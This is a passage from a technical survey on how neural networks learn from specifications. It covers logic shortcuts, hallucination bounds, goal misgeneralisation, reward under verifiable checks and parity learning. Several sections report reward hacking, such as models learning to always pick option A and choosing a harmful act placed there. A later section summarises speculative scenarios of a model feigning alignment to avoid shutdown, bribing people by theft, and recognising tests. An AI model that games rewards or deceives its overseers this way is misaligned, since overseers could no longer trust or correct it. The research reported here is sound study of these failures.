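The network trained on rule-first problems fell to chance on label-first problems only at six steps, and the one trained on label-first problems fell to chance on rule-first problems only at two or three steps. Later accounts often report these failures without mentioning that they occurred only at some depths. Training on both kinds of problem fixed them, but a small change to the label-first method, which gave the problems more alternative proofs, brought accuracy close to chance again.

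The networks had learned shortcuts, methods that are right on most training inputs but are not the specified one. One shortcut uses the number of rules in the problem. Extra rules can only make more things provable, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true". Among rule-first problems, 49.9% of those with 38 rules were true, but 92.7% of those with 80 rules were. This pattern follows from logic itself and appears under any natural way of sampling problems, so it is not a flaw in the data collection. But its strength varies between distributions, so a network that relies on it does worse when the distribution changes.

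Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by discarding problems until "true" and "false" were equally common at every number of rules up to 80, then training a new network on the rest. Its accuracy on six-step label-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the shortcut accounted for part of the failure, and other shortcuts presumably account for the rest. But to keep the training set at its original size, they had to generate ten times as many problems. Balancing three such features at once would take at least 55 times as many, and they conclude that nobody can find and remove all such features.

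That conclusion holds for networks that must answer immediately. György and colleagues generated similar but somewhat smaller problems and trained a transformer on rule-first examples that spelled out every step of forward chaining before the answer. On 2,048 problems of each kind, it scored 1.0 on rule-first problems and 0.999 on label-first ones, or about two mistakes. That is a large improvement, but the transformer is still not exact, and even a perfect score on a test of this size would not have shown that it was.

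### Choosing what the examples show

Even when the examples single out the right rule, training may take too long to reach it. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. György and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a small set of comparisons for which the maximum-margin classifier is exactly the right rule. They simulated training in infinitely small steps, and the classifier took so long to get every possible pair right that they plotted the time on an exponential scale.

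The comparison rule shows why this is hard. The weights have to roughly double from each binary place to the next, so for 32-bit numbers the top bit needs more than a billion times the weight of the bottom bit. But the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the predictions become more confident.

The loss can even lead away from the right rule. On data that nobody has selected carefully, the maximum-margin classifier is usually not the exact rule, and the number of examples it needed to become exact grew exponentially with m. György and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Guy Van den Broeck set a transformer's weights to solve a logic problem exactly and then trained it further on correct examples. The training destroyed the exact solution. (For some rules, such as parity, which asks whether a string has an odd number of ones, gradient descent faces further obstacles.)

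One remedy is to choose the examples instead of drawing them at random. For any linear rule on d-bit inputs, the maximum-margin classifier can recover the rule exactly from some set of at most 2d + 2 examples. For two 32-bit numbers, that is at most 130 examples instead of billions. This works because only the examples nearest the boundary determine where it lies. The boundary's direction is a weighted sum of differences between nearby positive and negative examples. In d dimensions, d + 1 differences are enough, and each involves two examples.

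A formal specification is an advantage here, because finding such a teaching set requires knowing both the target rule and the learner. György and colleagues expect the same 130 examples to teach a fully connected network very little. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and computing the smallest one may be infeasible. In Angluin's original model, the learner instead proposes a rule and a teacher answers with a counterexample, much as in the adversarial training of Ziegler and colleagues.

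The teacher also has to allow for the learner's mistakes. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, study learners that sometimes misjudge whether a rule fits an example. If a teacher uses 27 to teach "ends in 7", the learner may mistake 27 for a prime and settle on "is prime". The number 13, labelled "no", rules out "is prime" more safely. Telle and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-5-nano, a small language model from OpenAI, which had to work out which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides a given number. They first measured how often the model erred when asked about each divisor separately. When they taught with numbers that had caused few errors, the model picked the wrong divisor less than 10% of the time. With badly chosen numbers, it was often wrong more than half the time, and in some cases every time.

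Another remedy is to show the learner how each answer is computed. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, even with unlimited examples and a free choice of inputs. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) get around this by training on execution traces, as the recursive sorting learner did. At each step, a small network reads one square of an unlimited grid, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring square or jumps to a marked one. The traces record what the program read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state.

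In one study, networks trained on 25 recordings of binary additions with at most three digits learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Another network learned from 75 recordings to run any program written for a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. So few examples can be enough because the imitated program has 15 internal states and 9 symbols, which makes at most 135 different situations, however long the calculation lasts. The researchers then extracted a plain table of instructions from trained networks and, in eight cases, proved that it was equivalent to the original program. A proof for the networks themselves needs extra assumptions about their stability, which the researchers supported by measurement.

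Papazov and colleagues chose their tests with ties and similar difficult cases in mind. An earlier system, the Neural GPU, could add random binary numbers a hundred times longer than those in its training data, but it failed on sums with long carries, which random numbers seldom produce. Papazov and colleagues therefore also tested their system on numbers made of one repeated digit. No method, including theirs, can learn every program of this kind from a manageable number of recordings of manageable length.

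Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* that training itself can reach an exact rule for graph algorithms, such as finding the shortest route through a network of roads. Their neural networks learn the instructions for a single junction, and every junction then applies them repeatedly. The number of training examples required grows with the memory each junction needs and with the square of the largest number of roads that meet at any junction. The guarantee holds with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but it requires limits on memory and on the number of roads per junction, and the proof is for infinitely wide neural networks.

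### Facts that follow no pattern

Sorting, comparison and logic all have a short rule for the learner to find, but birthdays have no such rule. A register of births would be a complete specification for the question "when was this person born?", and it could correctly label any number of examples. But a learner could not use those examples to work out the birthdays of people left out of them, whatever its inductive bias.

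Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a lower bound on the errors of a base model, a language model that has completed only the first stage of training, learning to imitate text. Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible but false ones, p the distribution of the error-free training text, and q the distribution of the model's output. The model's error rate is q(E), the probability that it produces a false statement.

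The first step turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let e be the classifier's error rate on a mixture of half training text and half random false statements. The classifier can err by rejecting training text or by accepting a false statement.

1. It may accept false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it must produce accepted falsehoods at least as often as the judge accepts random ones.
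2. It may reject valid statements. Let δ be the difference between the total probability that p and q give to accepted statements. If the training text has a certain share of rejected statements, then so does the model's output, to within δ. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E| in the model, so the valid ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of this share. The rest must be false.

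Adding the two gives

q(E) ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ.

When every valid statement has hundreds of false alternatives, the middle term is tiny. A model that cannot recognise false statements will therefore produce them.

The second step estimates how often the judge has nothing to go on. Alan Turing found that the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be something new. Let s be the share of the N training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data. Then, with probability at least 99%,

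error rate ≥ s − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where k is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. Suppose there are 100 million examples, 20% of them the only mention of someone's birthday, and δ is zero. The two correction terms come to about 0.5% and 1.5%, so the model gives a false birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner that comes close to this bound, so it can't be raised much.

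The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of the other answers, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that the only other acceptable response is "I don't know", and that new questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Mistakes in the training text, or several ways of stating each fact, would probably increase the model's error rate. An earlier version of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include questions or the option to decline. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that result becomes vacuous when the training text is large compared with the number of unseen statements, unless there is a further assumption about how likely those statements are.

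The most important assumption is that δ is small, which requires the model to be calibrated, with probabilities that roughly match actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues argue that training on cross-entropy makes δ small. If δ were large, the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down, and training would already have made that improvement. But the models people use have also been through later stages of training, which have other objectives.

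### Declining to answer

A system can avoid the bound by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that answers questions from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it imitates the training text poorly, so its δ is large and it is consistent with the theorem.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' continued guessing largely to how developers score them. Of ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it. The paper proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t, awarding one point for a right answer and none for declining, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds t. At a threshold of 90%, a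 wrong answer loses nine points.

The company Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its test has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, so it measures how readily a model guesses rather than how much it doesn't know. In late 2026, the lowest rates on the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's models had much higher rates. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

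In November 2025, on an older, 6,000-question version of the test, the rates were 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The comparison is rough because the questions changed, but drops this large support the view that training could remove much of the guessing.

However, a model that declines to answer still lacks the facts. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score on the test, 54, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. That score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and left more than a third without a full answer.

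## Agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

A reward, like a set of labelled examples, can fail to determine what a system learns. If two goals earn the same reward in every situation that occurs in training, an agent may learn the one its designers did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent remains skilled in new situations but pursues the unintended goal.

An agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly even though its reward is correct, because it pursues the wrong goal. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block had a different problem, since it scored well on a faulty reward. An incompetent agent differs from both because it gets stuck or moves about aimlessly without pursuing any goal.

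### The coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level. A program generates the levels, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't help. But in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

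After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the right-hand end of the level, and it generally ignored the coin. It had never received a reward for simply going right, but going right had always led to the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variation reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level taught the agent to find them anywhere. This remedy is easy to apply if developers know which feature to vary.

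Counting collected coins can make the agent look better than it is, because it sometimes hits a coin by accident while running past. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may reflect only the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues' agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

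"Go right" and "go to the wall" both fit this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time. The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to it. Training on a correct reward had therefore produced two different wrong proxies in the same system. The critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, while the part that chooses moves had learned to go right.

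### A bad guide and a needless question

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in the right order, which changes each episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot that visited the spheres in the right order was often present, so following the bot was a good strategy.

The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected one penalty after another, scoring far worse than it would have by moving at random. The agent receives its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to change course. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This incompetence lowered the score much less, since an agent that does nothing or moves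 at random usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1. Nobody had designed the agent to fail, and it came from another project on learning by imitation.

The language-model example involved no reward and no change to any weights. Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, received a prompt with ten sample dialogues, each about an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asks for the value of every unknown and then gives the answer. On new expressions with one or three unknowns, Gopher produced the right number of questions. On expressions with no unknowns, it still tended to produce one. Given 6 + 2, it produced "What's 6?" before answering 8, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once it had all the variables. The ten dialogues fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer".

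### Does the word "goal" add anything?

One can object that these are ordinary shortcuts, and that calling them goals only makes them sound more alarming. Shah and colleagues' definition invites this objection because it counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not the system represents that goal internally. By this standard, an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background has the goal of detecting snow, and they include it among their examples. They add a useful condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the task.

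Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test, which compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of the path averaged over agents that pursue various rewards, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over fixed rules that optimise nothing. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a −log p of 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the path was about eight million times more probable under the first. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere, the values were 72 and 69, so the second explanation fit better. The researchers say this calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so they could not use it to settle the CoinRun case.

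The word "goal" is most useful when it predicts what a system will do in situations nobody has tried. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. Each maze requires different moves, so "it heads for the corner" predicts far more than a list of habits could. The same is true of the agent that followed the anti-expert, but "habit" describes the "What's 6?" response just as well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested the difference directly. Its agents that scored badly on the true goal were still skilled enough to score well on the proxy, which training had never rewarded.

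### Rewards that a program can check

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form. The model receives a problem x and writes reasoning and an answer, together called y. A program returns V(x, y) = 1 if the final answer matches the known solution, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average score.

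Using a formal specification this way removes scoring errors, including the kind human evaluators made with the simulated hand, at least where the check is complete. But even a correct score cannot show which of two goals an agent has learned if both earn that score equally often.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a language-model counterpart of CoinRun. The researchers turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by simply choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. For Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to guessing, and the share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%.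 Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not develop this preference for A.

Some models still worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, this happened on 19% of questions according to an automatic comparison of numbers, and on 66% according to a language model acting as judge, so its true frequency is uncertain. The habit also spread to other subjects. When Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful act and honest work, it chose the harmful act in 84% of samples if that was option A and never if it was option B. A further 200 training steps with shuffled options cured some models and not others. (The training began with a stage in which models answered with a letter and no reasoning, which may have made the shortcut easier to learn.)

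A model can reason correctly and answer wrongly because the reward applies only to the answer. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model makes G attempts at each problem, and attempt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each of those gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. That single number applies to the whole attempt, so the decisive step, a pointless detour and a lucky guess all get the same push.

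*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured how rewarding correct answers affects a model's reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at each point, forced the model to answer, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If cutting makes no difference, the model had in effect settled on its answer before reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks improved its accuracy, but on 19 of them the reasoning came to matter less to the answer. On tasks where the reasoning mattered little, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. The researchers could make the reasoning matter more by first training on a few good worked solutions, or by rewarding reasoning that affects the answer. The second method kept the accuracy gains, but it requires specifying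 something about the reasoning as well as the answer.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives another limit of pass/fail rewards from the formula above. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are 0, so their mean and every advantage are also 0, and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of training. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 98% chance of failing all of 16 attempts. The checker then marks all 16 wrong without identifying which came closest.

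Researchers therefore disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school maths problems it had solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. They conclude that training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

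Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, reached the opposite conclusion using puzzles in a programming language they had invented, which no model could have seen before. The base model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts. Training on pass/fail rewards did not help, as the formula predicts. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and the model improved slightly but still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. After they switched back to pass/fail rewards, the success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to almost 100%.

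Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, also found that reinforcement learning can teach new skills. Their model already knew two operations on strings of letters. Through reinforcement learning, it learned to apply one after the other, and then managed longer chains than any in its training. They argue, in reply to Yue and colleagues, that the pass@k pattern appears only on tasks where the base model already does well. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), a similar experiment with arithmetic, reinforcement learning lengthened the chains a model could handle only if earlier training had included some two-part examples.

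A controlled study suggests that both sides are right, but about different tasks. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but never improved pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose consistently when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally.

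Researchers still dispute how much of a trained model's ability was already in the base model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) let a base model write solutions to competition problems, but substituted the trained model's next word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. These results favour the view that most of the ability was already there. But each substitution changes everything the base model writes afterwards, and only the trained model had learned which choices to make.

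All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not settle what much larger systems learn. But they show that a complete specification can be a poor training signal for a task the model never solves. Under such a specification, a program that passes nine tests out of ten is still wrong, so Sun and colleagues had to start with a weaker one. Cai and colleagues used a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems per round, followed by reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5.

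### From small agents to capable systems

Shah and colleagues argue from their examples that goal misgeneralisation could lead to catastrophe in much more capable systems. The first steps of that argument are well supported. A correct reward can fit several goals, a learner can end up with the wrong one, and its skill can make the outcome worse than random behaviour, as happened with the anti-expert.

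It is much less clear how often this happens when no one arranges it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are little evidence of how likely such failures are. The effect of greater capability is not simple either, since the larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the option-A shortcut while Llama 3.1-8B did not. More varied training prevents the failures people anticipate, but some features never vary in training. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that learns to book restaurants rather than whatever its user prefers, and keeps booking them after the pandemic begins.

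Shah and colleagues extrapolate to deception by imagining a system that has an undesired goal and understands that people will shut it down if it misbehaves. It would act in training exactly like a system with the intended goal, so any reward based on behaviour would be the same for both. This conclusion holds if such a system exists, but the argument doesn't show that training would produce one. In their most detailed story, a programming assistant has the goal of getting people to click "merge" on its code, and it eventually steals billions of dollars to bribe them. They call the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason that rules out a catastrophe of this kind.

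*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model of one part of this scenario. The researchers trained a small language model to answer as one of two characters, "Alice" or "Bob", with equal probability. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice. The researchers had planted both characters, and they say that natural failures may look quite different. They did show that a correct reward can strengthen a policy that behaves well only where it recognises the training tasks. They also cite extensive evidence that leading models can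 often tell artificial tests from real use, which is the kind of recognition such a policy would need.

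## Parity and multiplication: what networks can represent and what training finds

A network may be unable to represent the right function, meaning that no setting of its weights computes it, or training may fail to find a setting that does. A perfect specification prevents neither failure. The second failure occurred in the logic experiments with BERT, where the network solved the problems when researchers set its weights by hand but learned shortcuts when they trained it.

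Parity is the standard test case for this gap. The task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. A program can do this by reading the string once and storing a single bit. Multiplication is a more familiar task that shows the same gap, and researchers have compared the internals of a network that learned to multiply with those of one that didn't.

### What one pass can compute

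A transformer turns each symbol of its input into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the symbol's position. Each layer then updates all the vectors at once. For every position, attention gives the other positions weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of their vectors. A small network then processes each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the answer comes from the vector at the final position.

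A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, so one pass allows only a fixed number of rounds of computation. Theorists compare this with circuits of fixed depth, which cannot compute parity if they are built from AND, OR and NOT gates and their size grows only polynomially with the input. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proved a similar limit for transformers with "hard" attention, in which each attention head reads only one position. Fixing a small share of the bits in the right way makes every head attend to those bits. The output then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, whereas parity depends on all of them.

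Real transformers use soft attention, which averages over many positions and can therefore count. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) explains that fixed-depth circuits can simulate them if the circuits also have threshold gates, which switch on when a weighted sum is large enough. Such circuits can compute both parity and multiplication, so this limit on what transformers can compute doesn't rule out either. If a standard conjecture holds, the limit does rule out some other tasks, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph of any size.

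Written intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought or scratchpad, remove the limit. Each symbol a transformer writes becomes part of the input to its next pass. A transformer that writes a hundred symbols makes a hundred passes through all its layers, and later passes can build on earlier results. With enough steps, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation.

### A function in which every bit matters

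The sensitivity of a function on a string is the number of bits that, when flipped individually, change the function's output. The string 1011 has three ones, and flipping any bit leaves either two or four, so the parity changes and the sensitivity is 4. The majority function, which asks whether more than half of the bits are ones, has sensitivity 3 on this string, because flipping the 0 doesn't change its output. On 1111 its sensitivity is 0. Averaged over all 16 strings of four bits, the sensitivity is 4 for parity and 1.5 for majority. For strings of n bits, parity's average sensitivity is n, while majority's grows only roughly in proportion to √n.

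Researchers can set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes parity. The transformer in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) does this with two layers. The first averages the bits, which gives k/n if k of the n bits are ones. Each position i also carries the number i/n and a sign that alternates between odd and even positions, and the second layer uses these to test whether position k is even. These position codes depend on the string's length, unlike those in ordinary transformers. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed this and other unrealistic assumptions by using four layers. They also proved that one layer is never enough, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, which is too slow for parity.

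Training may not find a function even when the network can represent it. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on up to 65,536 examples. The networks learned majority but failed to fit even the training data for parity. Ambiguous examples cannot explain this failure, because a network that had learned a wrong rule consistent with the examples would still fit them.

### Steep minima

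Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty by the shape of the loss landscape, in which each point is a setting of the weights, the height is the loss, and training moves downhill. A solution at the bottom of a broad valley is easy to reach, and small errors in the weights do little harm there, but training can easily miss a solution at the bottom of a narrow shaft.

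Transformers that compute parity on long strings sit in narrow shafts. Because attention takes averages, flipping one bit out of n typically changes an average by only about 1/n, and the network must magnify that small change into the opposite answer. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation, a standard operation that subtracts a vector's mean and divides the result by its spread. When the spread is tiny, the division greatly magnifies small differences. Let B be the total magnification across all layers, C a number that grows with the size of the weights, H the number of attention heads per layer and as(f) the average sensitivity of the function f. Then

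C · E[B²] ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n,

where E is the average over all inputs. For parity, the right-hand side grows roughly like √n, so longer strings need larger weights or more magnification. For majority it does not grow.

The same magnification makes the network fragile, because it also enlarges the effects of small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin's main theorem concerns a transformer that answers +1 or −1. If all the weights are changed randomly by a tiny amount, then as the inputs get longer, the average squared change in the output is no less than as(f)/n, minus a term that is negligible for wide networks. For parity, as(f)/n is 1, which is also the loss of a network that ignores its input and always answers 0. Random error in the weights, however small, therefore ruins the network's answers on long enough strings.

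Hahn and Rofin tested this on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the steepness around trained solutions rose with length. For majority and two other less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. With 25 bits, the loss on parity fell to zero just as the steepness jumped. Training can therefore find a parity solution at moderate lengths despite the steepness around it, although the researchers counted only runs that succeeded. The theorem also explains why a network that has learned parity on short strings usually fails on longer ones, since its weights would have to be exactly right.

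The theorem describes very long inputs and the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes, and it covers only transformers whose attention can read the whole string in both directions. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) strengthens one part of it. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged, at least when the inputs are long. Parity has no such strings, so random starting weights almost surely miss it. But the function that returns a string's first bit has no such strings either, and transformers learn it well in practice. A result about arbitrarily long inputs therefore may not predict what a transformer will learn at 50 bits.

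The difficulty also depends on the architecture. Recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a memory, learn parity easily and stay correct on longer strings.

### Gradients with almost no signal

Another argument applies to every network architecture, but to a harder version of the task. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) chose a secret subset of the d positions in a string, out of 2ᵈ possible subsets, and labelled each string by the parity of its bits in that subset. They asked how much the gradient, which the optimiser uses to adjust each weight, depends on the choice of subset.

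It hardly depends on it at all. Two parities over different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. For a given setting of the weights, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is an average of the label multiplied by some quantity that the network computes from the input. No single quantity can correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another. Its squared correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most its own mean square, so on average each parity gets only a 2ᵈ-th of that. The result is

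variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ᵈ,

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 bits, the typical difference between the gradients for different targets is at most about G/33,000, and every two extra bits halve it. In the researchers' experiment, a network large enough to represent every one of these parities made no progress beyond guessing at around 30 bits.

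Training fails because it learns through gradients, not because the examples contain too little information. Each labelled string gives one linear equation about the secret subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) points out that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the subset from a number of examples proportional to d. For 30 bits, a few dozen examples are enough.

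The argument requires the target to be unknown, whereas the parity of a whole string is one fixed function. Shoshani and Shamir therefore proved a separate result for fixed parities. They consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which can represent the parity of k bits with only k + 1 units. If k is large enough, gradient descent with added random noise leaves such a network exponentially close to useless unless the training time is exponential in k. (With ordinary settings, the theorem needs parities of hundreds of bits or more, while real training runs into trouble much earlier.)

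Neither argument shows that gradients can never teach parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the secret subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Researchers have also designed contrived networks in which gradient descent carries out Gaussian elimination. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the lack of signal to many other families of functions, but only if nobody has carefully tuned the input distribution, which a developer with a formal specification can do.

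### Writing the steps down

Parity becomes easy when the network writes down the running parity after each bit. For 1011, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the running parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so the sensitivity of a single step stays small however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write these steps and found little steepness even at lengths of around 300. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive a bound on the error on new inputs that grows linearly with string length when the network writes the steps, and exponentially when it does not. The bound assumes that the learner finds solutions with small weights and low steepness. They support this assumption with measurements but do not prove it for ordinary training.

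Labels for intermediate results can help even if the network never writes them. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on sets of images, each containing one sloping line, to find the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. As the number of images grew, a network trained only on the final answer stopped making progress, even with 20,000 training steps. Networks also trained on labels for each line's direction learned far faster, with only 2,500 steps.

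Developers often have many examples that give only the answer and few that show the working. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, reproduced this with the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of their training examples showed the running parities as worked steps, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million examples, a transformer that always chose its most probable next symbol was right only half the time.

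The transformer had in fact learned the long method. When the researchers sampled its answers at random according to its own probabilities, it wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and was then correct. Otherwise it guessed. Always choosing the most probable symbol hid this ability. Let p be the share of worked examples. The running parity after one bit is simply that bit, so a long answer always begins with a copy of the first bit, and a short guess matches it half the time. Once the network has written that symbol, the probabilities are

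continue: 2p/(1 + p), stop: (1 − p)/(1 + p).

Stopping is more likely whenever p is below one third. At p = 1/4, the probability of stopping is 60%, so the network always stops after one symbol and in effect reports the first bit as the parity.

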